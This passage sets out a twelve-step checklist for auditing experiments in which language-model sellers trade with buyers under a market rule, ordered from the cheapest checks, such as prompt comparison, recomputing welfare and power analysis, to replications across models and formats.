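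Zhu and Chang publish a nine-item checklist with their study. The longer one below starts with the checks that take the least work, so an auditor can stop as soon as one rules out the claim. Steps 1 to 5 need no new runs if the study's records are good, and step 6 needs no language model.

1. Write down the exact claim, whose gains count, and the smallest gain worth acting on.
2. Compare the prompts and code of the arms line by line. Any difference besides the rule has to become part of the claim. This step alone would have caught the fault in the first hotel experiment.
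3. Recalculate profit, buyer surplus and welfare from the individual deals, including encounters that ended without a sale.
4. Count the independent guests or markets, then work out the interval and the minimum detectable effect.
5. Count how often the rule did anything, such as blocking a question or making a seller forfeit a deposit. Count failed calls in each arm as well.
6. Run scripted sellers, including one that the rule must improve and one that it can't affect.
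7. Run one arm again with nothing changed, to see how much results vary by chance.
8. Raise the seller's weight on profit in steps and check that its prices respond.
9. Add a placebo rule, and test each real rule alone as well as together.
10. Repeat the main comparison on new guests chosen in advance, using the number that step 4 suggests.
11. Change the seller's model, the buyer's model, the product and the trading format, one at a time.
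12. Let sellers learn from their results and change their offers, and compare whole markets with and without the rule.
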